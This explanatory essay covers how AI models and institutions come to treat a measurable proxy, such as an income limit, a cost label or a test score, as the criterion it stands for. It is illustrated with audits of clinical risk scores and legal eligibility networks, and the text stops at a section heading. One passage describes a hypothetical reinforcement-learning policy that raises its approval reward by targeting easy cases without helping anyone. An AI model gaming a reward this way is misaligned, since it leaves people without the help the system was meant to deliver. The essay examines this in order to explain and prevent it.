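# When an AI system treats a learned proxy as the criterion it was meant to measure

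## What it means for a proxy to replace its criterion

People often have to base decisions on something they cannot measure directly. A hospital wants to know who needs extra care, a benefits office needs to know who is entitled to help, and a company training a chatbot needs to know which answers are good. The *criterion* is what the decision should depend on. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the criterion, and may be a score, a list of conditions, a reward or a database entry. *Operationalization* is choosing a proxy so that someone can measure or compute the criterion. *Proxy substitution* is the state in which a system or its users treat the proxy as a complete definition of the criterion, so that nothing outside the proxy counts as evidence any more.

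Suppose a city offers a grant to households that cannot afford to heat their homes. Being unable to afford heating is the criterion, C. Officials cannot read it off a form, because it depends on fuel prices, insulation, debts and health. So the city pays the grant to every household that earns under €20,000 a year, and this income limit is the proxy, P. C = 1 if a household cannot afford heating, and P = 1 if its income is under the limit. A household for which P and C differ is a *disagreement case*, and the share of such households is Pr(P ≠ C). A retired teacher on €23,000 who lives in a stone house with electric heaters may be one (P = 0, C = 1), as may a student on €9,000 whose rent includes heating (P = 1, C = 0).

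Proxy substitution happens when an official answers the teacher's letter by citing a €23,000 income, as if "cannot afford to heat" had always meant "earns under €20,000." Using an income limit is not in itself substitution, because the city can pay by income and still read letters from people just above the limit.

### How a model comes to learn the proxy

Now let the city train a model on its old files. A *neural network*, the kind of model behind most current AI, is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Facts about a household go in as numbers and a prediction comes out. In *supervised learning*, developers set the weights from past examples, each of which pairs an instance x with a *label* y, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. A loss function puts a price on each wrong prediction, and training nudges the weights, step by step, in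 whatever direction lowers the average price. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook, write that average for a model f and n examples as

R_S[f] = (1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

The formula contains the label but not the criterion. If the city's clerks filled in the "eligible" column by applying the income limit, then the label equals the proxy (y = P), and a model that predicts the labels perfectly just reproduces the income limit.

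Developers then test the model on examples they held back from training. Hardt and Recht point out that this tests the model on "more of the same", since the test examples come from the same process as the training examples. Here, the same clerks also labeled both sets.

*Reinforcement learning* works without labels of this kind. The model, which the field calls a *policy*, acts or answers and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The proxy now sits in the reward. (Some designs treat the reward as an observation about what the designer wanted, but ordinary reinforcement learning simply maximizes it.)

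### Why nobody notices

Suppose a town and a hill district each have 10,000 applicants. In both places, the income limit is right for every household in a well-insulated home but wrong for half the households in leaky homes, because that half earns more than €20,000 and still cannot pay the bill. In the town, 2% of homes are leaky, so Pr(P ≠ C) = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The city trains a model on the town's files, and the model learns the limit exactly. The hill district then adopts the model, but 60% of its homes are leaky, so Pr(P ≠ C) there is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30.

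| | Town | Hill district |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky homes | 2% | 60% |
| Disagreement cases, Pr(P ≠ C) | 1% | 30% |
| Model's accuracy against P | 100% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy against C | 99% | 70% |

In the hill district, the model refuses 3,000 households that cannot heat their homes, but the monitoring screen still shows 100% because it compares the model's decisions with P.

The results change little if the model predicts P imperfectly. For yes-or-no decisions, a model's error rate against C can differ from its error rate against P by at most Pr(P ≠ C). So a model that disagrees with P in 2% of cases in each place is wrong about C in at most 3% of cases in the town and between 28% and 32% in the hills.

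The usual test can even rank models backwards. A model that tracked real need without error would score 99% against the town's labels, one point below the copy of the income limit, so a buyer who relied on the score would reject it. A spot check wouldn't help much either, because 200 random files from the town contain only two disagreement cases on average, and an auditor could dismiss those as oddities.

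### Four points of failure

The label can be wrong, as it is in the town, where the clerks recorded the result of applying the limit when they should have recorded need. More files of the same kind or a larger network will not help, because the model already does what it was trained to do. Someone has to collect a better label, for instance by visiting homes.

Suppose every label now comes from a caseworker who has visited the home. The model may still learn only part of what the label reflects. Income alone predicts the label correctly in 99% of the town's cases, so a network that uses income and ignores the state of the walls already scores 99%, and the remaining 1% provides little training signal. Testing would reveal this fault only if the test included enough leaky houses.

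Optimization can also exploit the gap between P and C. Say the city trains a policy to choose which households receive a letter inviting them to apply, and rewards it with one point for each approved application. Students in heated residences are easy to reach and fall under the limit, so the policy learns to select them, and approvals rise without any home getting warmer. This failure is distinctive because training itself increases the share of cases where P and C disagree, by steering the policy towards those cases.

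The substitution can also happen outside the model, when an institution starts treating the score as the thing it was meant to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI researchers let test collections such as ImageNet (labeled photographs) and GLUE (language exercises) be "elevated to become definitions" of seeing and understanding language, then drew conclusions far beyond what the collections could support. This required a change only in how people interpreted the scores, not in any model. Public agencies risk making the same mistake. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that most automated decision systems in areas like criminal justice and health care compete on predictive accuracy, while no one is accountable for whether they do any good in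 use.

### What it is easy to confuse with

A clerk who types €32,000 for €23,000 makes a random error. Such errors affect all kinds of households, and more careful typing reduces them. It does not reduce disagreement cases, which cluster (in the hills, every one of them is a leaky house). Measurement specialists make the same distinction between reliability, whether a measure gives stable results, and validity, whether it measures the right thing. The income limit is extremely reliable, but the disagreement cases are failures of validity.

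Cheating is also different. An applicant who hides a second job falsifies P, and an audit of payslips will catch it. But every payslip in the hill district is genuine, and the letter-writing policy did what it was rewarded for without deceiving anyone.

A change in the population is harder to separate from proxy substitution, since the move to the hills raised disagreement from 1% to 30%. But the model had already substituted income for need in the town, where it wrongly refused 100 households, and the move made that existing fault do more harm. A change in population can also cause errors without any gap between proxy and criterion. If the model had learned to estimate the incomes of salaried workers and was then used on self-employed farmers, it would misjudge P itself, and its measured accuracy would drop.

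When a real system performs badly, it can be hard to tell whether it learned the wrong thing or is being used on cases unlike those it was built on. Liu and colleagues cite an outside validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (a life-threatening condition) while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. It did badly there, but those figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

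### Is there anything beyond the measurement?

All of this assumes that "cannot afford to heat" means something beyond the test for it. The physicist Percy Bridgman seemed to reject that kind of assumption. His laboratory at Harvard reached pressures at which every known gauge broke, so it was unclear what "pressure" meant when no instrument could read it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman answered that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view that became known as *operationalism*. Length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are then, strictly, two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) points out that if the measurement defines the concept, the measurement is automatically valid, and there is no point in asking whether it is. On that view, Pr(P ≠ C) is zero everywhere, including the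 hill district, and the teacher in the stone house can afford heat because €23,000 is more than €20,000.

Philosophers mostly regard this position as extreme and outdated, and Bridgman conceded in 1938 that the famous sentence went too far when taken out of context. But the worry behind it was a good one. Bridgman thought that when two procedures give the same numbers wherever both apply, this is only a practical reason to use one word for both. It doesn't justify assuming that they will agree elsewhere. Income and need agreed in 99% of the town's cases, and the shared name was applied to the hill district as well.

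Psychologists embraced operationalism more eagerly than physicists did. Edward Tolman, who worked with rats, operationalized hunger as time since last feeding. The rival view came from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Someone who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues, they argued, will not accept elapsed time as its equivalent, because elapsed time ignores how much energy the animal has burned. What such a person wants from a measure is *construct validity*, the degree to which it captures the concept it claims to measure. (Cronbach and Meehl use "criterion" for an outside measurement against which one checks a test. By the definitions above, that is one more proxy.)

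"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposes checking a measure of something nobody can observe by looking at what it correlates with. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more support, because the test might be measuring academic ambition. In the paper's example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Such evidence never proves a measure correct, but it supports some degree of validity, which the investigator should state as definitely as possible.

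The rest of their argument gives reasons not to dismiss proxies altogether. The human judgment used as the standard may be no better than the test. Their imaginary psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Sometimes a proxy should also replace its criterion. People first had reason to trust thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot. The readings then proved more regular than people's sense of heat, with melting points that hardly varied from sample to sample, and a theory of heat eventually explained why. The thermometer replaced the original standard, and evidence from outside the thermometer justified the change.

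Jacobs and Wallach brought this framework to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade text. Most of its checks also apply to the grant. The city can ask whether the limit covers everything relevant to affording heat, whether it agrees with other signs such as unpaid energy bills, and whether it also picks up something unrelated, such as being a student. The easiest check, which the city could have done without collecting any data, is whether the measure changes as the concept should. If the price of heating oil doubles overnight, more households cannot afford heat, but the number of households under €20,000 stays the same.

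Researchers often don't check whether a proxy measures what it is meant to measure. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice in which a researcher uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then calls the distance between two lists "novelty". Even if those numbers split cleanly into a part c that carries the concept and a part z that carries topic and style, the squared distance between texts i and j is ‖c_i − c_j‖² + ‖z_i − z_j‖². The researcher can't tell from the total how much each term contributed, so a paper may score as novel because its jargon is unfamiliar.

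### Criteria that no list can complete

Construct validity treats C as something definite, if hidden. For legal and everyday terms that may be too generous. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most words for things in the world have an *open texture*: no list of conditions settles every future case. Gold seems precisely defined. But what if a substance passed every chemical test for gold and gave off a new kind of radiation? Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that, for Waismann, neither past usage nor the facts would decide whether to call it gold. Waismann set this apart from vagueness, which more accurate rules can cure. One can sharpen "tall" by naming a height, whereas nobody can write a rule against surprises they have not imagined. (Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture*, thinks Waismann drew the contrast badly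 and that Wittgenstein had a more precise version of the idea.)

The grant has the same gap. Suppose a company gives free heat to anyone who keeps a rack of its computers in the cellar, and a household with no money accepts. The grant's wording does not settle whether this household can afford to heat its home, and whoever drafted it never considered the case. Until somebody decides, C has no value for that household, so strictly speaking there is no answer to whether P is wrong about it. The income limit still produces a result immediately. Ogleznev (2022) notes in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* that Waismann exempted logic and mathematics from open texture. The numerical test "less than 20,000" has some of the same precision, but the meaning of "income" can still be disputed.

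The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car is one. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart traced the difficulty to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not yet decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Formalism, in Hart's sense, hides this by treating a few features of the plain cases as necessary and sufficient in every other case, which makes outcomes predictable but means "blindly prejudging" cases nobody has seen. Hart's account of formalism very nearly describes proxy substitution. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits Hart's 1958 debate with Lon Fuller, who went further and held that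 the words of a rule can never determine an outcome by themselves, even in the plain cases.

Hart thought people need some rules they can apply to themselves without asking anyone, so he did not conclude that officials should decide everything afresh. A household that knows the income limit, for example, can work out whether to apply. On his account, every legal system balances that certainty against leaving some questions open until a real case raises them, and can err in either direction.

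## Checking what a clinical score was trained to predict

Hospitals and insurers buy scores that rank patients by risk, urgency, or expected benefit from an operation. Vendors report how well a score predicts its target, but the buyer has to find out what that target is. Sometimes it is data recorded for another purpose, such as billing.

A buyer or developer can check in four steps:

1. State the criterion in a sentence that names no database field. "Patients who will become seriously ill next year unless someone coordinates their care" works. "High-risk patients" doesn't, because it leaves open what they are at risk of.
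2. Name the label exactly, with the period it covers. "Health risk" is a product description, while "total medical spending over the next twelve months" is a label.
3. Trace how an entry gets into that column, and who drops out on the way. A diagnosis appears only if a patient booked a visit, a doctor ordered a test and someone entered the code.
4. Take patients with equal scores and compare them, group by group, on measures of the criterion that do not come from the label.

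The first three steps require some conversations but no patient data. The comparison at equal scores requires the scores and the health records but not the vendor's code, so a hospital can do it even if the vendor keeps the model secret. Documentation helps with the tracing. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) makes 29 recommendations for people who compile health data to document its limitations, and counts missing documentation as a limitation.

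Ordinary accuracy testing on held-out data checks only how well a model predicts its label, not whether the label was a good choice. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates operationalization (choosing the outcome to predict) from prediction, two steps that developers tend to merge. To check the choice of outcome, it recommends, among other things, the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns remain. It also suggests testing the model against several other outcomes that experts consider relevant, since a model trained on a good label should predict those reasonably well too.

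### A score that predicted bills

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is a model for this kind of audit. It examines a commercial score that American health systems use to select patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and primary care doctors considered whether to enroll those between the 55th and 97th.

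The program's criterion was need, because health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. The model was trained to predict total medical spending in the coming year. Its inputs were age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs from the previous year's insurance claims, and they excluded race.

The researchers had scores, later costs and health records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured. They first checked the score against the costs it was trained to predict. It did well, and an auditor who checked only this would have approved the model. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5%, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

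Then they replaced cost with illness. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, an unbiased score needs

E[H | R = r, Black] = E[H | R = r, White]

at every score r, where E stands for the average. This failed badly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs agreed. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, anemia and cholesterol.

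The reason is that hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own perceptions of patients. Whatever the mix of causes, a better cost model would not have helped, because even a perfect prediction of spending would reproduce the gap. The Oracle Test reveals this kind of fault.

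### What changing the label did

The best-known number from the audit is a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally sick. The rise measures how far the score was from treating equally sick patients equally, not the effect of retraining the model on a corrected label.

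To isolate the effect of the label, they trained three new models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only the outcome being predicted. The table shows what each model captured in its top 3% of patients.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
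| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Relabeling nearly doubled the share, from 14.1% to 26.7%, though this was still far short of the simulated figure. The models perform similarly on the usual measures, so someone choosing between them on overall accuracy would have had little reason to expect such different groups of patients.

Human review did little to correct the fault. Doctors saw extra information about each referred patient, and 19.2% of the people who entered the program were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked from the same score bands.

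Total cost is a doubtful label even for a hospital that wants savings. There is a reasonable case for it, because the program exists partly to save money and patients with large future bills may offer the largest savings. High-risk care management did lower total spending in the largest Medicaid accountable care organization in Massachusetts. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programs mainly work by preventing sudden deterioration, so avoidable costs would be a better label. A hospital that wants savings should also write "savings" as its criterion in the first step.

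### Cost-trained scores since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or training process. With this label, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

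In 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, as *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) tells evaluators to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Some developers also choose prediction targets more carefully. When UCLA Health built a model to predict hospital admissions and emergency visits, it excluded admissions for childbirth because nobody was trying to prevent them.

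Cost is still used to judge these models, though. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) describes newer AI models as an advance because they found 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for traditional methods. That is good evidence that the models find expensive patients, but a buyer who wants to find the sickest patients still has to do the comparison at equal scores.

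What if cost is the only label available? Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that giving the model less information can help. Let Y be need, Y′ cost, X the inputs that two models share, and Z some extra inputs that only the fuller model uses. If Ŷ is the fuller model's prediction, then adding Z changes the mean squared error against need by

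E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first two terms together give the improvement in predicting cost, which is never negative and here counts against the fuller model. The extra inputs help only if, among patients who are alike on X, higher predictions go with greater need strongly enough to outweigh this improvement. Past spending may not meet that condition. If two patients have the same illnesses but one lives next door to a clinic, last year's bills will help predict next year's bills but won't help much in predicting who will be sicker.

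Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data, which the original team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past costs and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients for enrollment. But more inputs usually help when the label differs from the criterion only by random noise.

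Comparing labels can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the same problem, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as candidate labels. The method could still identify the label that minimized the bias, so a developer can drop a bad label before building anything with it.

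### When "negative" means "never tested"

A recorded diagnosis is a less obvious proxy for illness than cost, but it is still a proxy because it depends on whether someone tested the patient. Suppose two clinics each see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have diabetes. The first clinic tests 90 of those 100 and the second tests 50. If the database records everyone without a positive test as negative, the recorded rates are 9% and 5%, and a model trained on these records will treat patients at the second clinic as healthier. Checking the model against held-out patients from the same records won't reveal the error, because the same kinds of people went untested.

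Chang and colleagues call this disparate censorship. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a dataset whose history can look in order even though its labels reflect clinical routine instead of disease. A more accurate diabetes test would not help, because the missing patients never took one. The developer should store "not tested" separately from "negative" and compare testing rates among patients with similar symptoms. The strongest check is to test a random sample of patients, regardless of what their doctors ordered.

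Sometimes a past decision leaves a case without a label. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate. Labeling the uninvestigated cases as safe would be a guess.

Undertesting also affects the cost audit. Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic conditions from recorded diagnoses, and the Black patients in their sample made fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94). Some of the Black patients' illnesses may therefore have gone unrecorded, which would make the true gap wider than 26.3%. The blood results are a useful second source, but they too exist only for patients who had blood taken.

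### Outcomes that past treatment has already changed

A clinical score can be trained on complete, correct labels that don't measure what doctors need to know. In the 1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit. It reached an AUC of 0.86, which means that it had an 86% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. But a second program learned readable rules from the same records, including one that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

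*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) explains that doctors knew asthma made pneumonia dangerous and often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Suppose that with ordinary care, 15% of asthmatic patients and 10% of other patients would die, and that intensive care cuts the rate for asthmatic patients to 5%. A model trained on the records will correctly report 5% for asthmatic patients. If a hospital then sends them home because of that number, their death rate will return to 15%.

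Tal uses the term *target specification bias* for this mismatch between what decision-makers want to predict and what the labels stand for, which can exist even when every label is right. The doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care, and no hospital has records of that. More data from the same hospital would not remove the bias, because its doctors would still treat asthmatic patients differently. The comparison at equal scores would also miss the bias if the auditor used deaths. The auditor needs something measured before treatment began, such as oxygen levels on arrival.

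Tal recommends asking what variable the labels reflect, what variable they are intended to reflect, and how the intended variable differs from the one needed for the decision. Developers usually ask the first two questions and skip the third. To answer it, they need to specify which treatment to hold equal, then estimate the outcome under that treatment using causal methods and clinical knowledge. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and colleagues in which models that ignored past interventions underestimated the risk of high-risk people who would respond best to help, the people it is most important for a program offering that help to find.

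Nobody can directly check a prediction about a world that didn't happen, but Tal draws on the science of measurement to argue that its uncertainty can be estimated. The official definition of the second refers to a cesium atom free of all disturbance, which no laboratory can produce, so physicists estimate how far each clock departs from that ideal and report the uncertainty. Medicine has much weaker theory to draw on, so the uncertainty will be larger. Tal concedes that choosing the imagined scenario takes judgment (it makes little sense to ask what diagnosis a child with asthma would have received as an adult). The recorded outcome is sometimes the right one to predict, as when a manager planning how many beds pneumonia patients will occupy next winter wants to know what happens under the care they really get.

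### Five years of benefit from a liver

The United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit Score depends on two predictions of this kind. Since 2018 a national scheme has used it to offer livers from deceased donors to most patients on the waiting list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models behind it. M1 predicts survival on the waiting list, and M2 predicts survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between them, in days, over a horizon of five years:

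benefit = expected days alive with a transplant − expected days alive without one

The score counts only the first five years, so nobody can gain more than about 1,826 days, however long they would live. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a 65-year-old would live one year without and ten with. The younger patient would gain 27 years and the older one nine. Within the first five years, however, the younger patient gains two years and the older one gains four, so the liver goes to the older patient.

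Figures based on patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, supplemented with synthetic data, show the same pattern. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the standard UK measure.

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
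| Survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The middle row shows the effect of the five-year horizon. Over a lifetime, one would expect the younger group to live much longer after a transplant, but within five years the two groups look the same. Almost all of the difference in the score therefore comes from M1, the prediction of how soon people die without a liver.

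M1 has a version of the asthma problem. Before 2018, transplant centers chose recipients by estimated need. The sickest patients would tend to receive a liver and leave the list early, so nobody saw how long they would have lived without one. The model's estimates for them have to be based on the patients who stayed on the list. If its estimates for younger patients are wrong, the other term in the subtraction can do little to offset the error because of the five-year limit.

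*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison), published in *The Lancet* in March 2023, warned of the problem and argued for transparency. In the Edinburgh figures, an older patient could reach a score likely to bring an offer while still too well to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant, whereas many younger patients needed disease severe enough to count as highly urgent to reach such a score. Many clinicians would find this odd. The American and Eurotransplant (continental European) schemes did not prioritize patients by age in this way.

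The designers have a serious case for the score. Using registrations that the models had not been trained on, they simulated allocation by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the two combined, then compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life. The combined score performed best. In its first two years, the scheme used the score to allocate 68% of livers from donors after brain death to the patients it was designed for. Deaths on the waiting list fell, survival from the date of listing rose, and survival after transplant did not worsen. Death rates also became more even across age groups. If older patients really were dying sooner because they could not get a liver, a fair scheme should give them more livers.

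It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the score, because the same reform replaced regional allocation with a national list. Two years of monitoring can show that fewer people died while waiting, but not whether a 30-year-old lost decades of life. Allen and colleagues say that monitoring continues, both to keep the score up to date and to investigate signs that it disadvantages some patients. Doctors can also take an exceptional case to a national appeals panel. A longer horizon would bring the score closer to lifetime benefit, but M2 would then have to predict survival over periods with less follow-up data. I expect reasonable designers to disagree about this trade-off.

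### What did the sepsis model learn to call sepsis?

As discussed earlier, the Epic Sepsis Model did poorly in an outside validation, but the results could not show why. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the validation covered 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to look at about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Moving the alert threshold would trade missed cases against false alarms without changing the AUC.

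These figures don't show what the model's training label recorded, and "sepsis" in a hospital database can mean several things. It may be a billing code entered after discharge, the time a doctor ordered antibiotics, or the time a patient's vital signs and blood results crossed a set of thresholds. A model trained on antibiotic orders learns to predict whether a doctor suspects sepsis. It could score well against that label and still be useless at the bedside, because its alerts would tend to arrive after the doctor already suspected it.

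A hospital can distinguish a bad label from ordinary poor performance by grading the same alerts twice, once against the vendor's label and once against an independent clinical definition of sepsis. Good results on the label but bad results on the clinical definition suggest that the label is the problem. Bad results on both suggest that the model is weak or does not suit the hospital's patients, and retraining on local data may help. Repeating the test with only the alerts that came before the first antibiotic order is also useful, since a large drop in performance would mean that the model's predictions had depended on what doctors were already doing.

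Sánchez cites the sepsis validation as a case of decay that nobody noticed in routine use, and the cost score as a case of a misspecified label. The second description is justified because researchers compared the cost score with both cost and illness. The cause of the sepsis result will remain unclear until someone compares the vendor's label with the clinical one.

### Is construct validity enough?

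Adebamowo and colleagues think reviewers need a broader test, which they call *representational veracity*. This is the extent to which stored data, and the models people build from them, still represent patients and their conditions accurately and responsibly when the data are used, not only when they are collected. Reviewers would examine where the data came from and how they changed, whether labels and categories still identify what they are meant to, whether the original permissions cover the new use, and whether the affected communities can contest that use.

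Their main argument against relying on construct validity is that a conventional evaluation would have endorsed cost as a reliable measure of health care *use* and approved the score. That is true only if the evaluator takes use to be the construct. The program was looking for need, and Cronbach and Meehl's method would have the evaluator check cost against other signs of need. Cost fails that check, since Black patients had more illness and worse blood results than White patients at the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues' audit is nearly a construct validity study. A careless evaluation would have passed the score, either by stopping at the overall correlation between cost and illness or by testing only how well the model predicted bills, but that is a reason to do the validity check properly.

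The liver score better supports the position of Adebamowo and colleagues. Even if it measured five-year benefit without error, and so had excellent construct validity, we still wouldn't know whether the sixth year of a patient's life should count, or whether livers should go to those who gain most or to those who will die soonest. Construct validity takes the construct as given. Adebamowo and colleagues also want reviewers to ask whether it is the right one to pursue, which does go beyond measurement. Writing the criterion in plain words before training exposes the same choice, provided that patients and clinicians can read it and object.

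The proposal includes ten questions for reviewers, who would ask all ten of studies that make claims about subgroups, equity, public health, clinical use or transfer to new populations. For lower-stakes work, they would ask only whether the strongest claim goes further than the weakest link in the data can support. Adebamowo and colleagues derived their four areas by reasoning and then tried them on well-known cases, so it is unclear whether two hospitals using the questions would reach the same verdict on the same score.

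Their advice on what to do after a bad finding is more immediately useful. Whoever proposes the use must still justify it, and the response depends on the fault. Reviewers can restrict the claim, approve the work on condition that better documentation follows, or refuse it when a clinical claim rests on data already known to fail in the relevant population. Under this approach, a hospital that discovers its risk score was trained to predict cost could keep the score for forecasting next year's budget and stop using it to choose patients.

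## Testing whether a model has learned a legal eligibility rule

A benefits office often has its eligibility criterion in writing, as a list of conditions in a statute, whereas a hospital has no correct definition of need to look up. An auditor can therefore test a benefits model more directly, by inventing applicants, working out from the law what each should receive, and comparing those answers with the model's output. Choosing the applicants is the hard part, because even a large random sample can miss a serious fault.

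Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, demonstrated this with a fictional benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

1. be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man);
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
3. be the patient's spouse;
4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
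6. live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon wrote a program to generate 2,400 applicants and trained neural networks to predict who qualified. The conditions depend on 12 facts about each applicant, and the program added 52 irrelevant ones, for a total of 64 inputs, or *features*. Half the applicants qualified. The other 1,200 were in six groups of 200, each built to fail one condition, with the remaining facts filled in at random. On 2,000 new applicants generated the same way, three networks scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%.

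Bench-Capon then took applicants who met every other condition and varied only their age, from 0 to 100. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at the pension age. In two of the networks it stayed close to 1 throughout, so they would have approved a five-year-old who met the other conditions. The third network, which had the lowest score, did respond to age, but it approved people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women differed by 15 years instead of five. None of the networks had learned the distance condition at all.

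### Why four conditions are enough for 99%

Most of the ineligible applicants fail several conditions at once. An applicant generated to fail the age condition also has a random bank balance and contribution record, and will usually fail on one of those too. A network can therefore correctly reject most of these applicants without using their age.

In his explanation, Bench-Capon assumes that a random applicant fails any given condition half the time. A network that has learned only the spouse condition, and ignores the rest, rejects the 200 applicants generated to fail that condition and half of the other 1,000. A network that has learned four conditions rejects the 800 generated to fail those. Each of the four also rules out half of those left from the other 400, so the number wrongly accepted falls to 200, 100, 50 and finally 25.

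| Conditions known | Caught by design | Caught by chance | Total of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 800 | 375 | 1,175 | 99.0% |

Bench-Capon gives the last figure as 98.95%, which is very close to what the networks scored.

The assumption of one half is too cautious. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, rebuilt the data and published the range of each feature. Only 6 of the 32 possible contribution records contain four or more payments, so a random applicant fails that condition 81% of the time. About 70% fail the capital condition. The average ineligible applicant fails 4.1 conditions, one by design and about three by chance. Of the 400 applicants built to fail on age or distance, 1.4% meet the other four conditions (0.19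 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3). A network that applied those four conditions and ignored age and distance would wrongly approve about six of 2,400 applicants, for an accuracy of 99.8%.

### Training on applicants who fail only one condition

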